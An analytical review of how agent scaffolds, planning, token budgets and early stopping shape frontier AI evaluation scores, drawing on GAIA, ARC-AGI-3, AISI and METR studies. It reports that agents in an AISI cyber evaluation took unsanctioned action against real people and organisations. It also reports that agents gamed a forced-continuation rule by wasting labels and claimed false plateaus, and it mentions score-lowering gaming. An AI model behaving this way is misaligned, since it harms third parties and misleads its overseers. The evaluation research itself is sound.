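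That conclusion is sound as worded, but the data are weak evidence that the gap *grows*. The regression can't distinguish Opus's gain from Sonnet's; both were 3.3-fold. With the faulty runs counted as wrong, Haiku has the largest gap at both levels. The three models that Starace expected to be less sensitive have a smaller average gap than Sonnet and Haiku in every column of the table (17 versus 24 points at Level 2 with the faulty runs left out). Five models are too few to establish a trend in either direction, and the claim that the strongest models are the most sensitive rests largely on Opus's result at one level.

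GPT-5.5, which did best in the plain loop at Level 2, gained least from the other scaffolds. Even the 6-point gap between its best and worst scores may be due to chance. Random variation alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of three scores, and none of the direct comparisons between two scaffolds was statistically significant for this model.

### How much of the gap is planning?

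The 28-point difference for Opus does not measure the value of planning alone, because the scaffolds also had different tools. The plain loop had a web browser that the agent operated page by page. The other two scaffolds had a text editor and a search tool, in most cases the model provider's own. The benchmark depends heavily on finding facts online, so better search could account for much of the difference. It could also explain why agents in the plain loop averaged 22 tool calls per attempt at Level 2, while those with a planner averaged only 6 to 9, since one search can replace several steps in a browser.

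The two scaffolds with planners had the same tools, so comparing them avoids this problem. These are the Level 2 scores with the faulty runs left out:

| Model | Plain loop | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
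| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Haiku scored 26 points lower without a rater or a chance to revise the plan, and at Level 1 its score with a fixed plan was only about half its score in the plain loop. The same change lowered Sonnet's score by 3.5 points and Opus's by 1.3, and neither drop was statistically significant. Gemini scored 11 points higher without the rater. Within the Claude family, the value of checking and revision falls sharply from the weakest model to the two stronger ones, as predicted. This holds at both levels and however we treat the faulty runs. The comparison doesn't test whether Opus still needs a planner, because both scaffolds had one.

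The study also removed planning that the models might have done themselves. Starace's registered plan had reasoning switched on, but the final runs left it off because pilot runs showed that its cost varied unpredictably between providers. Models trained to reason before acting therefore had to act without reasoning, and the planner's prompt restored some of that reasoning. As a result, the experiment compares outside planning with very little planning, whereas the prediction is about how outside planning compares with the model's own.

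Reasoning may not have been off for every model. The runs left the reasoning option unset, which the testing software treats as disabled, but models that reason by default might still have done some reasoning. If Gemini and GPT-5.5 did, that would help explain why the rater scaffold clearly beat the plain loop at Level 2 only for Claude models. The logs didn't keep any reasoning text, so there is no way to tell from them whether this happened.

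The fault makes Opus's true gap hard to estimate. Counting the faulty runs as wrong gives a gap of 14 points, but it attributes an error in Anthropic's software to the scaffold. Leaving them out assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. That seems optimistic, because the fault tended to occur after compaction had removed older material, and runs long enough to need compaction probably involved harder questions. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points, before any correction for the tools.

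The study's results on error recovery also give less support to outside planning than the averages suggest. Across models at Level 2, agents with a planner and a rater reached a correct answer after a failed tool call 57% of the time, compared with 51% for agents with a planner but no rater and 38% for agents in the plain loop. But the 57% average includes a score of 100% for Haiku that is based on a single run. GPT-5.5, whose runs contained the most errors, recovered in 65% of cases in the plain loop and 66% with a planner and a rater.

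Starace also expected a written plan to help most on questions that came with files, such as spreadsheets. Only one of the ten combinations of model and level supported this, and that result disappeared when Starace excluded the faulty runs. There were only 16 such questions, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all ten of the Level 2 ones correctly in the plain loop.

A plan can save money even when the model is strong. Gemini with a fixed plan had the highest Level 2 score in the study and the lowest cost, at 23 cents per correct answer compared with 49 cents in the plain loop. These costs leave out some provider charges, and the better search tool may explain part of the improvement here too.

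### A pause and a scripted reset

Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, left the model's reasoning enabled and changed much less. The experiment started with a general agent built on Codex, with a small script that restarts the conversation if the model stops before the task is over. The baseline instruction was to continue until the task was complete. The changed instruction was to continue while confident, but to stop and report any problem or uncertainty.

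The script answers these reports without human input. It reminds the model of the goal, suggests rereading the task description if necessary, and tells the model to continue. The baseline agent gets the same reminder whenever it stops, so the changed instruction mainly makes the model stop more often. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, the changed instruction raised the average score in all four configurations, by 1.4 to 7.3 points.

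Rodionov then compared this general agent with one built for ARC-AGI-3. The specialised agent sorts its observations by level and attempt, has to keep a written description of how the game works, and leaves restarts to a script. It receives no extra rules or solutions. To measure how much the scripted restarts contribute, Rodionov added only those to the stop-and-report agent. The task description already included instructions to reset after losing a game and to avoid resetting otherwise. In the new version, the model had to report the loss, and the script then reset the game.

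| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop and report | With scripted reset | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

The scripted reset closed between 34% and 60% of the gap between the stop-and-report agent and the specialised one. This is a surprisingly large effect for such a small rule, given that the model already knows it. Part of the effect may come from the extra pause, because the script also reminds the model of its goal after every loss. Either way, the model had the information and tools but did not use them reliably. This is a spurious failure by METR's definition, and it persisted in a fairly capable model after extensive agentic training.

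With better models, the specialised agent's advantage shrinks in points but grows as a share of the score that the baseline misses. Its lead over the baseline falls from 26 points in the weakest configuration to 8 in the strongest, largely because scores are approaching 100%, much as on SWE-bench Verified. The share of the missed score that it recovers rises from 35% to 79%.

A better scaffold may also help simply by making the model do more work. On ARC-AGI-3, the stop-and-report agent cost 2% to 52% more than the baseline, by a measure that weights different kinds of tokens roughly according to their price. For GPT-5.5 at high effort, the specialised agent cost almost seven times as much as the baseline. At extra high effort, the baseline scored 50.5%, only three points below the specialised agent at high effort, and cost a quarter as much. For this model, more private reasoning raised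 the score nearly as much as the specialised scaffold did, as we would expect from the first premise.

Extra work is a less convincing explanation for the gain with GPT-5.6 Sol, however. At extra high effort, the scripted reset added 7.3 points and raised token costs by only 11%. But Rodionov did not run the agents with equal budgets and says the experiments can't separate better use of information from additional inference.

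Rodionov developed the changed instruction on ARC-AGI-3, so its success there might reflect tuning to those games. AGI Maze, a set of text labyrinths, is a better check because Rodionov did not use it to choose the instruction. The stop-and-report agent did better there in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.2 points, and slightly worse in the eighth. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the differences ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3. Each of these averages comes from only two or three repetitions of the full task set, so the smallest differences are weak evidence. Still, the changed instruction plausibly helps least on command-line work, which resembles the tasks that developers train on most.

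Another of Rodionov's experiments suggests that a model has to be capable enough to benefit from outside help. Before each scored labyrinth, the agent worked through seven tutorial mazes with open maps. This practice lowered GPT-5.5's scores in every configuration, in one case from 66.7% to 58.2%. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores by about two points at extra high effort and had mixed effects at maximum effort.

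### Weaker models at a desktop

An experiment with computer-use agents fits the prediction better. In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) generated office and web tasks by having models carry out simple steps, each building on the last. They then combined the steps into a single instruction. Tasks range from one step at Level 1 to six at Level 6. The agent sees a screenshot and writes code that moves the mouse or types. Xie and colleagues first tested models in a minimal loop, then in Agent S3, a scaffold that adds explicit planning and checks on intermediate results.

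Agent S3 roughly doubled the success rates of the two weaker models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, on Level 1 tasks. Xie and colleagues call these gains substantial. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, they emphasise that these models had the highest scores with the scaffold, rather than how much it added. This suggests that the weaker models gained most, though a measured difference in gains would be firmer evidence.

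Doubling a low score is also easier than doubling a high one. In the minimal loop, o4-mini solved 18% of Level 1 tasks. Doubling that to 36% multiplies the odds of success by about 2.6, less than the 3.3 that Starace measured for Opus on GAIA. The tasks and scaffolds differ too much to compare these numbers closely, but they show that doubling a weak model's score need not be a larger effect than a smaller-looking rise for a strong model.

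Planning should matter more as tasks get longer. GPT-4.1 solved no tasks above Level 3 in the minimal loop, but with Agent S3 it solved five of the 50 Level 6 tasks (10%). GPT-5.1 with the same scaffold solved 62% of tasks at Level 1 but only 14% at Level 6. So the scaffold made some long tasks possible for the weaker model, but the stronger model was barely ahead on the longest ones. People solved 70% of a sample of those tasks. Misplaced mouse clicks and misread screens often caused failures in the minimal loop, and a better plan does little to prevent either. An earlier version of the scaffold with a simpler self-check gave similar gains, so the details of the checking may not matter much.

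Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, tested how much of a plan an agent needs from outside by inserting the opening steps of an earlier successful run into its history and letting it continue. When the task was to build a machine-learning model that predicts a property of a material, one or two good steps were enough to beat the usual score. When the agents had to identify an unknown molecule or the ions in a solution, they improved only if they received almost all of the successful run. A good start helps when the rest of the job is routine, but in an investigation the agent has to revise its ideas as results come in, which a plan written beforehand can't do for it.

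### Does the model or the scaffold explain more?

Findings seem to conflict on whether the model or the scaffold explains more of the variation in agents' scores. In a study called Exgentic, Bandel and colleagues ran five general-purpose agent designs with five models on six benchmarks. According to Rodionov's summary, the choice of model explained more of the variation than the agent design among closed-source models, although the design still mattered for any given model. Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more than models.

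Gundlach and colleagues used results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 18 models and records cost as well as accuracy. Most of its benchmarks pair a general scaffold with one made for that benchmark. They began with a regression of this form:

L(p) = a + b · ln(price) + c

Here L(p) is again the log-odds of success, price is the cost of running the model on the benchmark, and c is a separate constant for each benchmark. The equation explained about 52% of the variation, after an adjustment for the number of terms. Adding a constant for each scaffold improved the fit more than adding one for each model instead.

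Including price in the regression changes what it measures. Suppose a small model scores 40% for $10 and a large one scores 70% for $100 in the same scaffold. If better models generally cost more, the price term predicts most of that difference, leaving little for the model constants to explain. But if two scaffolds run the small model for $10 each and score 40% and 60%, price can't explain any of the difference, so the regression attributes all of it to the scaffold constants. Gundlach and colleagues' result is therefore about how models and scaffolds affect performance at a given price, while Exgentic's is about how they affect performance regardless of price.

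A buyer is right to hold price constant. Gundlach and colleagues found that, in the strongest cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost, a saving they compare to two years of falling prices. But when a safety tester is asking whether a model can do something dangerous at all, controlling for price removes part of what makes the model capable.

The structure of the leaderboard also favours scaffolds. Most specialised scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so each scaffold's constant can be fitted to that benchmark's results. A model gets a single constant across all its benchmarks, so if it is good at programming but poor at browsing, its constant averages the two. Gundlach and colleagues built up their regression in steps because scaffolds and benchmarks overlap so much, but that does not remove this advantage. They also warn that their results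 depend on the general scaffold used as a baseline, and that specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

A third analysis, by Ríos-García and colleagues, covers more than 25,000 agent runs on scientific tasks. They estimated each model's reasoning ability from separate test questions and attributed 41.4% of the explained variation in success to it, compared with 1.5% for the scaffold. But while the models ranged from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, they tested only two scaffolds, a ReAct loop and a loop with structured tool calls, and neither had a separate planner or rater. The small figure for scaffolds shows that two similar loops give similar results, but it can't support the paper's broader claim that scaffold engineering won't repair agents' reasoning.

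Starace's GAIA scores show how much such shares depend on which models are included. We split the variance of the fifteen Level 2 scores in the table above into a part for each model's average, a part for each scaffold's average, and a remainder for how particular models respond to particular scaffolds. The model accounts for 75% and the scaffold for 13%. If we remove Haiku and Sonnet, leaving three leading models whose average scores are within five points of one another, the model's share drops to 5% and the scaffold's rises to 62%, even though the scaffolds are the same. If we count the faulty runs as wrong, removing Haiku and Sonnet lowers the model's share from 89% to 61% and raises the scaffold's from 4% to 27%, so the model still accounts for more of the variance.

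Exgentic and the leaderboard analysis can therefore both be right. Exgentic applied general designs without adapting them to each benchmark, which probably kept the differences between scaffolds small, and it did not factor in the cost of each result. Gundlach and colleagues compared general scaffolds with specialised ones and took price into account.

A share of variance also doesn't show whether a scaffold that helps one model will help another. On GAIA, Gundlach and colleagues found that two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their relative order when both moved from the general scaffold to one designed for research. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own work made every model cheaper and more accurate. A tester with a single model needs to know how far that model's score moves between scaffolds. In Starace's study,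 the score moved by 6 points for GPT-5.5 and by somewhere between 14 and 28 for Opus 4.7 on the same 86 questions.

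## Token budgets and persistence

Even with the model and scaffold fixed, a score depends on how long the agent works. A model that needs only a plain agent loop may still look much weaker than it is if the tester ends the run too early or the model stops with budget left. The prediction's third premise is that a model will get a near-best score "given an adequate budget", so it matters how large an adequate budget is and whether the model will use it.

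### How scores rise with the budget

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published results from cybersecurity tasks run with unusually large token budgets. AISI's agents could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and compaction let them continue after their context windows filled up. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models could not do them. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Older models gained less than those released in November 2025, and since AISI used the same type of scaffold for all of them, the difference probably lies in the models. The long runs cost only about $10 on average and less than $60 at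 most.

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, explain the smooth rise by looking at individual tasks. Successful runs on the same task tend to need similar numbers of tokens, so the chance of success stays near zero until the budget reaches a threshold, then climbs fairly steeply. If the thresholds for different tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget makes about as many new tasks solvable as the last. The thresholds also mean that many short runs can't replace a long one. An agent that needs about 20 million tokens for a task will rarely solve it in any of ten runs of 2 million.

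AISI allows models only 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks progress over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the limit keeps results comparable, and that without it models succeed too often for AISI to calculate their time horizons. Using this limit, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of task the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

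AISI's *More compute, more capability* recalculates these horizons for larger budgets. At the frontier, the 80% horizon rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rises from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If a doubling time of 4.7 months shortened in proportion, it would become about 2.9 months.

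The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. In AISI's earlier description of the tasks, the longest would take an expert 12 hours and only six would take eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer ones, the 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation. AISI also used a penalised fit, a statistical method that can give a finite horizon even when a model solves nearly every task, so the estimate depends partly on the penalty.

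AISI also calculated the scores at smaller budgets from longer runs, counting a run as a failure if it had not succeeded within the smaller budget. METR (2026) points out that this is equivalent to a run with a smaller budget only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the budget it expects. An agent that knows it has 2.5 million tokens may choose a quicker method, so the scores at small budgets could be too low, which would exaggerate the gain from larger ones. METR says it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

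*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) provides most of the evidence beyond cybersecurity. It tested three generations of Claude and GPT models on five benchmarks, using one plain agent loop with compaction. Newer models solved tasks that older ones had not, and on most benchmarks they succeeded more consistently on tasks within their reach. They used tokens more efficiently on only some benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than their successors, but the test included only twelve problems, so this is suggestive at best. AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

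These gains did not require an elaborate scaffold, which supports the prediction. But testers need to allow larger token budgets as models improve. If they keep last year's limit, the test may miss more of what a new model can do than it did with the old one, even if the new model is easier to set up.

### The cost of longer tasks

AISI compared the human time for each task with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. The data cover 78 of AISI's cybersecurity tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The relationship is roughly a power law:

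N(t) = c · t^α

Here N is the number of tokens, t is the time in hours that the task takes a person, and c is the number of tokens needed for a one-hour task. AISI's estimates of α range from about 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if α is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if α is 0.7.

Suppose a one-hour task takes 2 million tokens. This figure is an assumption for the sake of the example. A 20-hour task would then take between

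2 million × 20^0.7 ≈ 16 million

and

2 million × 20^1 = 40 million tokens.

AISI's simulated attack on a company network, "The Last Ones", is a task of about this length. It has 32 steps and would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, a figure within the calculated range. An agent limited to 2.5 million tokens would have failed however capable it was.

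The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the result depends on the assumed 2 million. AISI also reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of its longest narrow tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens each, whereas on the assumption above an eight-hour task should take 9 to 16 million. For an eight-hour task to take 2.5 million, a one-hour task could use no more than about 300,000 to 600,000 tokens, and a 20-hour task would then take only about 5 or 6 million. The network attack evidently takes far more tokens per hour of human work than the narrow tasks do, unless the experts' time estimates are badly off. AISI timed only a few people on its six longest tasks.

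Other measurements also suggest that the power law is only a rough guide. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of what models can do without written reasoning, finds that a tenfold longer time horizon goes with about fifteen times as many reasoning tokens. At that rate, an exponent of about 1.2, the 20-hour task in the example would take nearly 70 million tokens. But the study counts only reasoning tokens, so its exponent needn't match AISI's.

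Human effort predicts token use poorly among coding tasks that are closer in length than AISI's. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds a rank correlation of only 0.32 between experts' difficulty ratings and the tokens agents used. About 7% of tasks that experts rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. These results are compatible with the clear trend in AISI's data, which extend to much longer tasks and include only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each. But the spread is a reason for testers to set budgets well above the trend line.

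High token use is not necessarily a sign of brute force. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more tokens because tasks are larger from using more tokens on the same task. In AISI's power law, as tasks get longer, tokens per hour of human work stay constant if α is 1 and fall if α is 0.7. If α is 1, a budget of 30 million tokens for 20 hours of expert work is no more generous than 1.5 million for one hour.

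### Why a larger budget sometimes changes nothing

In METR's tests on software tasks, by contrast, quadrupling the token budget barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's preliminary time horizon. METR was comparing its own scaffolds with those of the models' makers, and first gave the model 8 million tokens per task. In Claude Code, the model's score had not clearly levelled off by that point. METR worried that agents short of tokens might "panic" and submit whatever they had, so it repeated the measurement with 32 million.

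Opus 4.5 can benefit from long runs on other tasks. In McFadyen and colleagues' cybersecurity data, all ten models, including Opus 4.5, were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. The contrast may be modest, because "still improving" could mean as little as one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. But it suggests that whether more tokens help depends partly on the tasks, and perhaps on the scaffold.

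The starting budget also matters. McFadyen and colleagues calculated how much models gained when the budget rose from the usual published limit to a much higher one:

| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Limit tested | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
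| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their usual token limits are already high. AISI reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. METR's rerun also started from a fairly large budget. It shows that 8 million tokens were enough for Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks, but a much smaller budget might have been too low.

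That explanation doesn't work for HealthBench, because its usual token limit is tiny. HealthBench asks models for medical advice and grades their replies against criteria written by doctors. All six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that the difference is due to feedback. An agent that attacks a computer quickly finds out whether the attack worked, and a coding agent can run its code. Both can learn from each failure, so extra tokens allow more useful attempts. On HealthBench the model has no tools, and nothing in the task shows whether a doctor would approve of the advice.

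A comparison within cybersecurity is consistent with this explanation. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), agents solved more of Cybench's offensive tasks as their budgets grew, because they could run more commands and had more chances to recover from mistakes. On BOTS v1, a test of defensive investigation, larger budgets brought no meaningful improvement. An agent that misreads the evidence may get no sign of its mistake. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so feedback is only one possible cause of the different results.

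McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect of feedback more directly. Agents could submit an answer, revise it and submit again, up to 999 times. In half the runs, the scaffold showed the agent after each submission whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, its partial score. In the other half, it showed only a confirmation that the answer had been saved.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 with feedback and 12.7 without. The difference was not significant on the other three benchmarks. This makes sense for Terminal-Bench, since agents at a command line can often check their own work. On HealthBench, the scaffold supplied feedback that the agents otherwise lacked, but it still made no significant difference. The models may lack the medical knowledge,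 or the model that graded the replies may not have given better ones higher scores.

The feedback on Humanity's Last Exam is also more than a tester could normally justify. A model that is told whether each guess is right can find the answer by elimination. Even without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct. This measure suits an attacker, who can usually see which attempt worked, but it overstates how useful the model would be to someone seeking medical advice, who has to pick one answer without knowing which is best. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

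HealthBench scores do rise if the extra tokens go into separate attempts. When the budget was split across ten runs instead of spent on one, the chance that at least one run reached a set standard rose from 50% to 78%. The models could therefore produce better advice more often than single runs indicated, but someone would have to pick out the better answer from the ten.

### When agents stop themselves

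A higher token limit does not help if the agent stops before reaching it. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a separate model judged that three answers in a row were essentially the same. Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of runs ended this way on four of the five benchmarks. On the fifth, Terminal-Bench, 66% did, and the rest ran out of tokens. Some of the agents that repeated an answer had already found the right one. The others had settled on a wrong answer, and a larger budget would not have helped them.

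joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post from METR staff, gives a similar example from machine-learning research. On PostTrainBench, an agent gets ten hours to improve a small language model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several OpenAI models stopped after an average of two to four hours, although longer runs tended to score higher. That correlation doesn't prove that the agents should have continued, since an agent may stop because it has run out of good ideas.

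*Inverse Rubric Optimization*, from Fulcrum, a company that studies long-running agents, describes a task in which researchers can vary the budget precisely. The agent writes instructions for another model, which uses them to write poems. A judge scores the poems against hidden criteria, which the agent has to work out. Each score uses one "label" from a fixed supply. Results are scaled so that a poem writer without guidance scores 0 and one that can see the criteria scores 1.

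As the label budget grew, agents used more labels but a smaller share of the budget. Claude Fable 5 did better than the other models with few labels, but its score did not improve at the largest budget, where it was about level with the older Opus 4.6.

In June 2026 the researchers tried to change this with prompts and scaffold changes, mostly with Opus 4.6 as the agent. The most effective prompt told the agent that it could learn the task from the scores and that near-perfect results were possible. Adding this message alone raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.13 to 0.41 at a budget of 1,000 labels. The prompt did not make agents use more labels. At a budget of 10,000, agents whose prompt combined this message with general advice on strategy used fewer labels than before but about 1.3 times as many tokens, apparently because they thought harder about each result.

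Simply forcing the agent to continue worked badly. One scaffold intercepted every final submission and told the agent to work harder. In 13 of 15 runs at the largest budget, the agent eventually claimed that it had exhausted its options or reached a plateau, then stopped using labels with more than half its budget left on average. Another scaffold did not let the agent finish until it had used 95% of its labels. Agents got past this by retesting old instructions in very large batches, which used up labels but taught them little.

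Clearing the agent's context worked much better. In the "handoff" scaffold, whenever one agent submitted, a new one took over with the best instructions so far, a summary from its predecessor and all the earlier results. Frequent compaction had a similar effect. Handoffs combined with the prompt roughly doubled the score at every budget. They helped even at small budgets where agents already used nearly all their labels, because the agents spent more tokens thinking about each result.

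Anthropic's engineers dropped context resets once Opus 4.5 no longer needed them for coding. But on these poetry tasks, a later Claude model gained a lot from something very similar. Testers can't assume that part of a scaffold is obsolete everywhere just because coding agents no longer need it.

The poetry results come from one unusual kind of task with only five judges. The most effective prompt also told the agent that the task was learnable, which the researchers knew and the agent did not. In a test of a dangerous ability, the testers may not know whether success is possible either, but they can still tell the agent that it is, as a determined attacker would.

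Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, found that fresh starts can also help when agents don't quit. They gave four commercial agents 100 million tokens for each of 14 open-ended problems and resumed the session whenever an agent stopped early. They then compared these sessions with the simplest alternative, starting again from scratch and keeping the best result, to judge whether the agents were still using their tokens well.

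The value of starting again is easy to calculate. If one side makes n independent attempts and the other makes m, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best. The first side therefore wins with probability n / (n + m), and its odds are n to m. On the Elo scale, which converts odds into rating points, the difference is

400 · log₁₀(n / m)

Making ten times as many attempts therefore adds 400 points on any task. Agents at first gained more than 400 points from ten times as many tokens, because they built on their earlier work. With larger budgets they gained less than 400, and it was then better to spend tokens on a new session than to continue the old one. On a packing puzzle, three parallel sessions beat one long session with the same total budget by 264 points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons. The three sessions also beat ten short ones by 355 points.

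McFadyen and colleagues' results on the three benchmarks where agents work with tools are compatible with this. Splitting the budget into ten runs became worthwhile only at budgets of about 5 to 30 million tokens, and newer models gained less from splitting. Long sessions thus seem to be getting more productive, but in Liu and colleagues' tests they still had diminishing returns despite constant, precise feedback. The best human programmers did not slow down in the same way, and on contest problems that both attempted, they kept improving for days and overtook the agents.

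Early stopping mainly gives a safety tester more reason to doubt a low score. The remedies are generic and take little work once someone has found them, as with OpenAI's memory settings for ARC-AGI-3. But a tester can't tell from a flat curve whether the agent has reached the limit of its ability or has stopped trying anything new. Several of the poetry agents described their instructions as optimal when they gave up, but agents that took over from a predecessor on the same tasks reached higher scores.

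## Choosing and reporting the scaffold in an evaluation

Before the first run, testers have to choose the tools, the memory, any planning done outside the model, and the budget. The right setup depends on the purpose of the test. To compare models, testers usually give them all the same minimal scaffold. To predict how a model will perform for its users, they need the scaffold those users will have. To estimate the most a model can do, they try several scaffolds and take the best result. Each of these setups can give misleading results, for different reasons.

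### What the score is for

Using the same scaffold for every model can still favour some of them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from testing bodies in nine countries and the EU, recommends always grading every model the same way but allows prompts and settings to differ, because a prompt that works badly with one model reveals little about what that model could do. In METR's tests, Triframe suited GPT-5 and the plain loop suited Claude Opus 4.5, so using either scaffold for both would have favoured one of them. Gundlach and colleagues found that model rankings change considerably with the scaffold on most benchmarks in their data, though they stay largely the same on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems.

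A minimal scaffold is easier to defend when an evaluation compares a model with people. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold that let the model write and run code. For one maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then one for the combat rules, and then one to predict the patrols. Since the human players had no such tools, ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

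When an evaluation is meant to predict performance in deployment, Gundlach and colleagues recommend fixing the scaffold that people will actually use. The resulting score applies only to that pair of model and scaffold, and it becomes outdated when either changes. The test conditions must also match those of deployment. METR ran Codex and Claude Code without a user, which is a fair test of unattended work but a poor guide to how these products perform with a programmer watching.

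Success rates also miss much of what a user would notice. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tests several scaffolds with two models and finds that a model's pass rate varies by at most 8 percentage points across scaffolds, while the tokens used per solved task vary by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also had its own typical failures, which appeared with both models. OpenCode's runs, for example, tended to idle until time ran out.

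Testing agents under realistic conditions can also be dangerous. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cybersecurity evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A tester may therefore have to withhold internet access that an attacker's agent would have, and accept that the tested agent will score lower.

The best of several scaffolds is the natural choice for a safety test, because an attacker can also try several. Its score is still only a lower bound on the model's ability, since nobody can try every scaffold. It is also a poor basis for ranking models unless each has received similar effort, which the models in METR's time-horizon study had not. If the tester chooses the scaffold by its score on the final test, that score is too high, for reasons explained below.

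### METR's procedure

METR's March 2024 guidelines set out how to estimate the ceiling. They assume a development set of tasks for improving the agent and a separate test set for scoring it.

The procedure starts with basic elicitation. The tester makes sure the model has had at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and pursuing a goal, and puts it in the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in writing, use a command line and work on tasks too long for its context window. If it is noticeably worse at such basics than earlier models, something is wrong with the setup.

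Next, the tester runs the agent on the development set and sorts its failures into spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs. This takes a lot of judgement, so METR gives some criteria for calling a failure spurious. An attentive person with no special expertise should be able to spot and correct it, and a model such as GPT-4 should be able to learn to recognise it. It should also recur, mostly in the same direction. For example, always assuming that tasks are easier than they are is a spurious failure, while misjudging their difficulty in both directions is a real one.

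The tester then improves the agent and runs it again. This cycle can stop once no spurious failures remain and the tester has dealt with every other major type of failure. It can also stop once the tester has dealt with the five most important types and finds that new ones have appeared. Without this second condition, the work might never end.

The agent attempts the test set only at this point. The tester may still rerun test tasks to remove spurious failures, but real failures count. Because a company might want its model to look harmless, METR adds that testers must not use their discretion over reruns to lower the total score, and it treats a significant drop after reruns as evidence of gaming.

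Someone then reads every test run that fell short of the top score and writes down why. This can uncover faults that average scores don't show. When METR investigated the tasks on which Codex and Claude Code had done unusually badly in February 2026, it found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks.

Testers can also look for problems in the pattern of scores. The success rate should fall from nearly 100% on the easiest tasks to nearly zero on the hardest, so frequent failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. Scores that vary widely between runs of the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, suggest an unclear instruction, a crash or a lucky guess. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the tester has fitted the agent too closely to the development tasks.

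The last step is outside review, in which a third party checks the transcripts to confirm that each failed run has an explanation and that the rules allow the failure to stand. The testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team later tests this claim by trying to do so. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way when it published these guidelines.

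### What agentic training changes

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a shorter routine for 2026 models. METR uses a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold, often one of its own two or a product from the model's developer, and makes any changes needed to remove spurious failures. It then runs each task in a larger test set six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. The evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR attributes much of the delay to broken infrastructure and faulty tasks.

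The missing step is fine-tuning for general agency, which developers now do themselves, spending far more than any tester could afford. Training has also removed many of the bad habits on the 2024 list, such as malformed tool calls. Both steps now take testers less work, as predicted.

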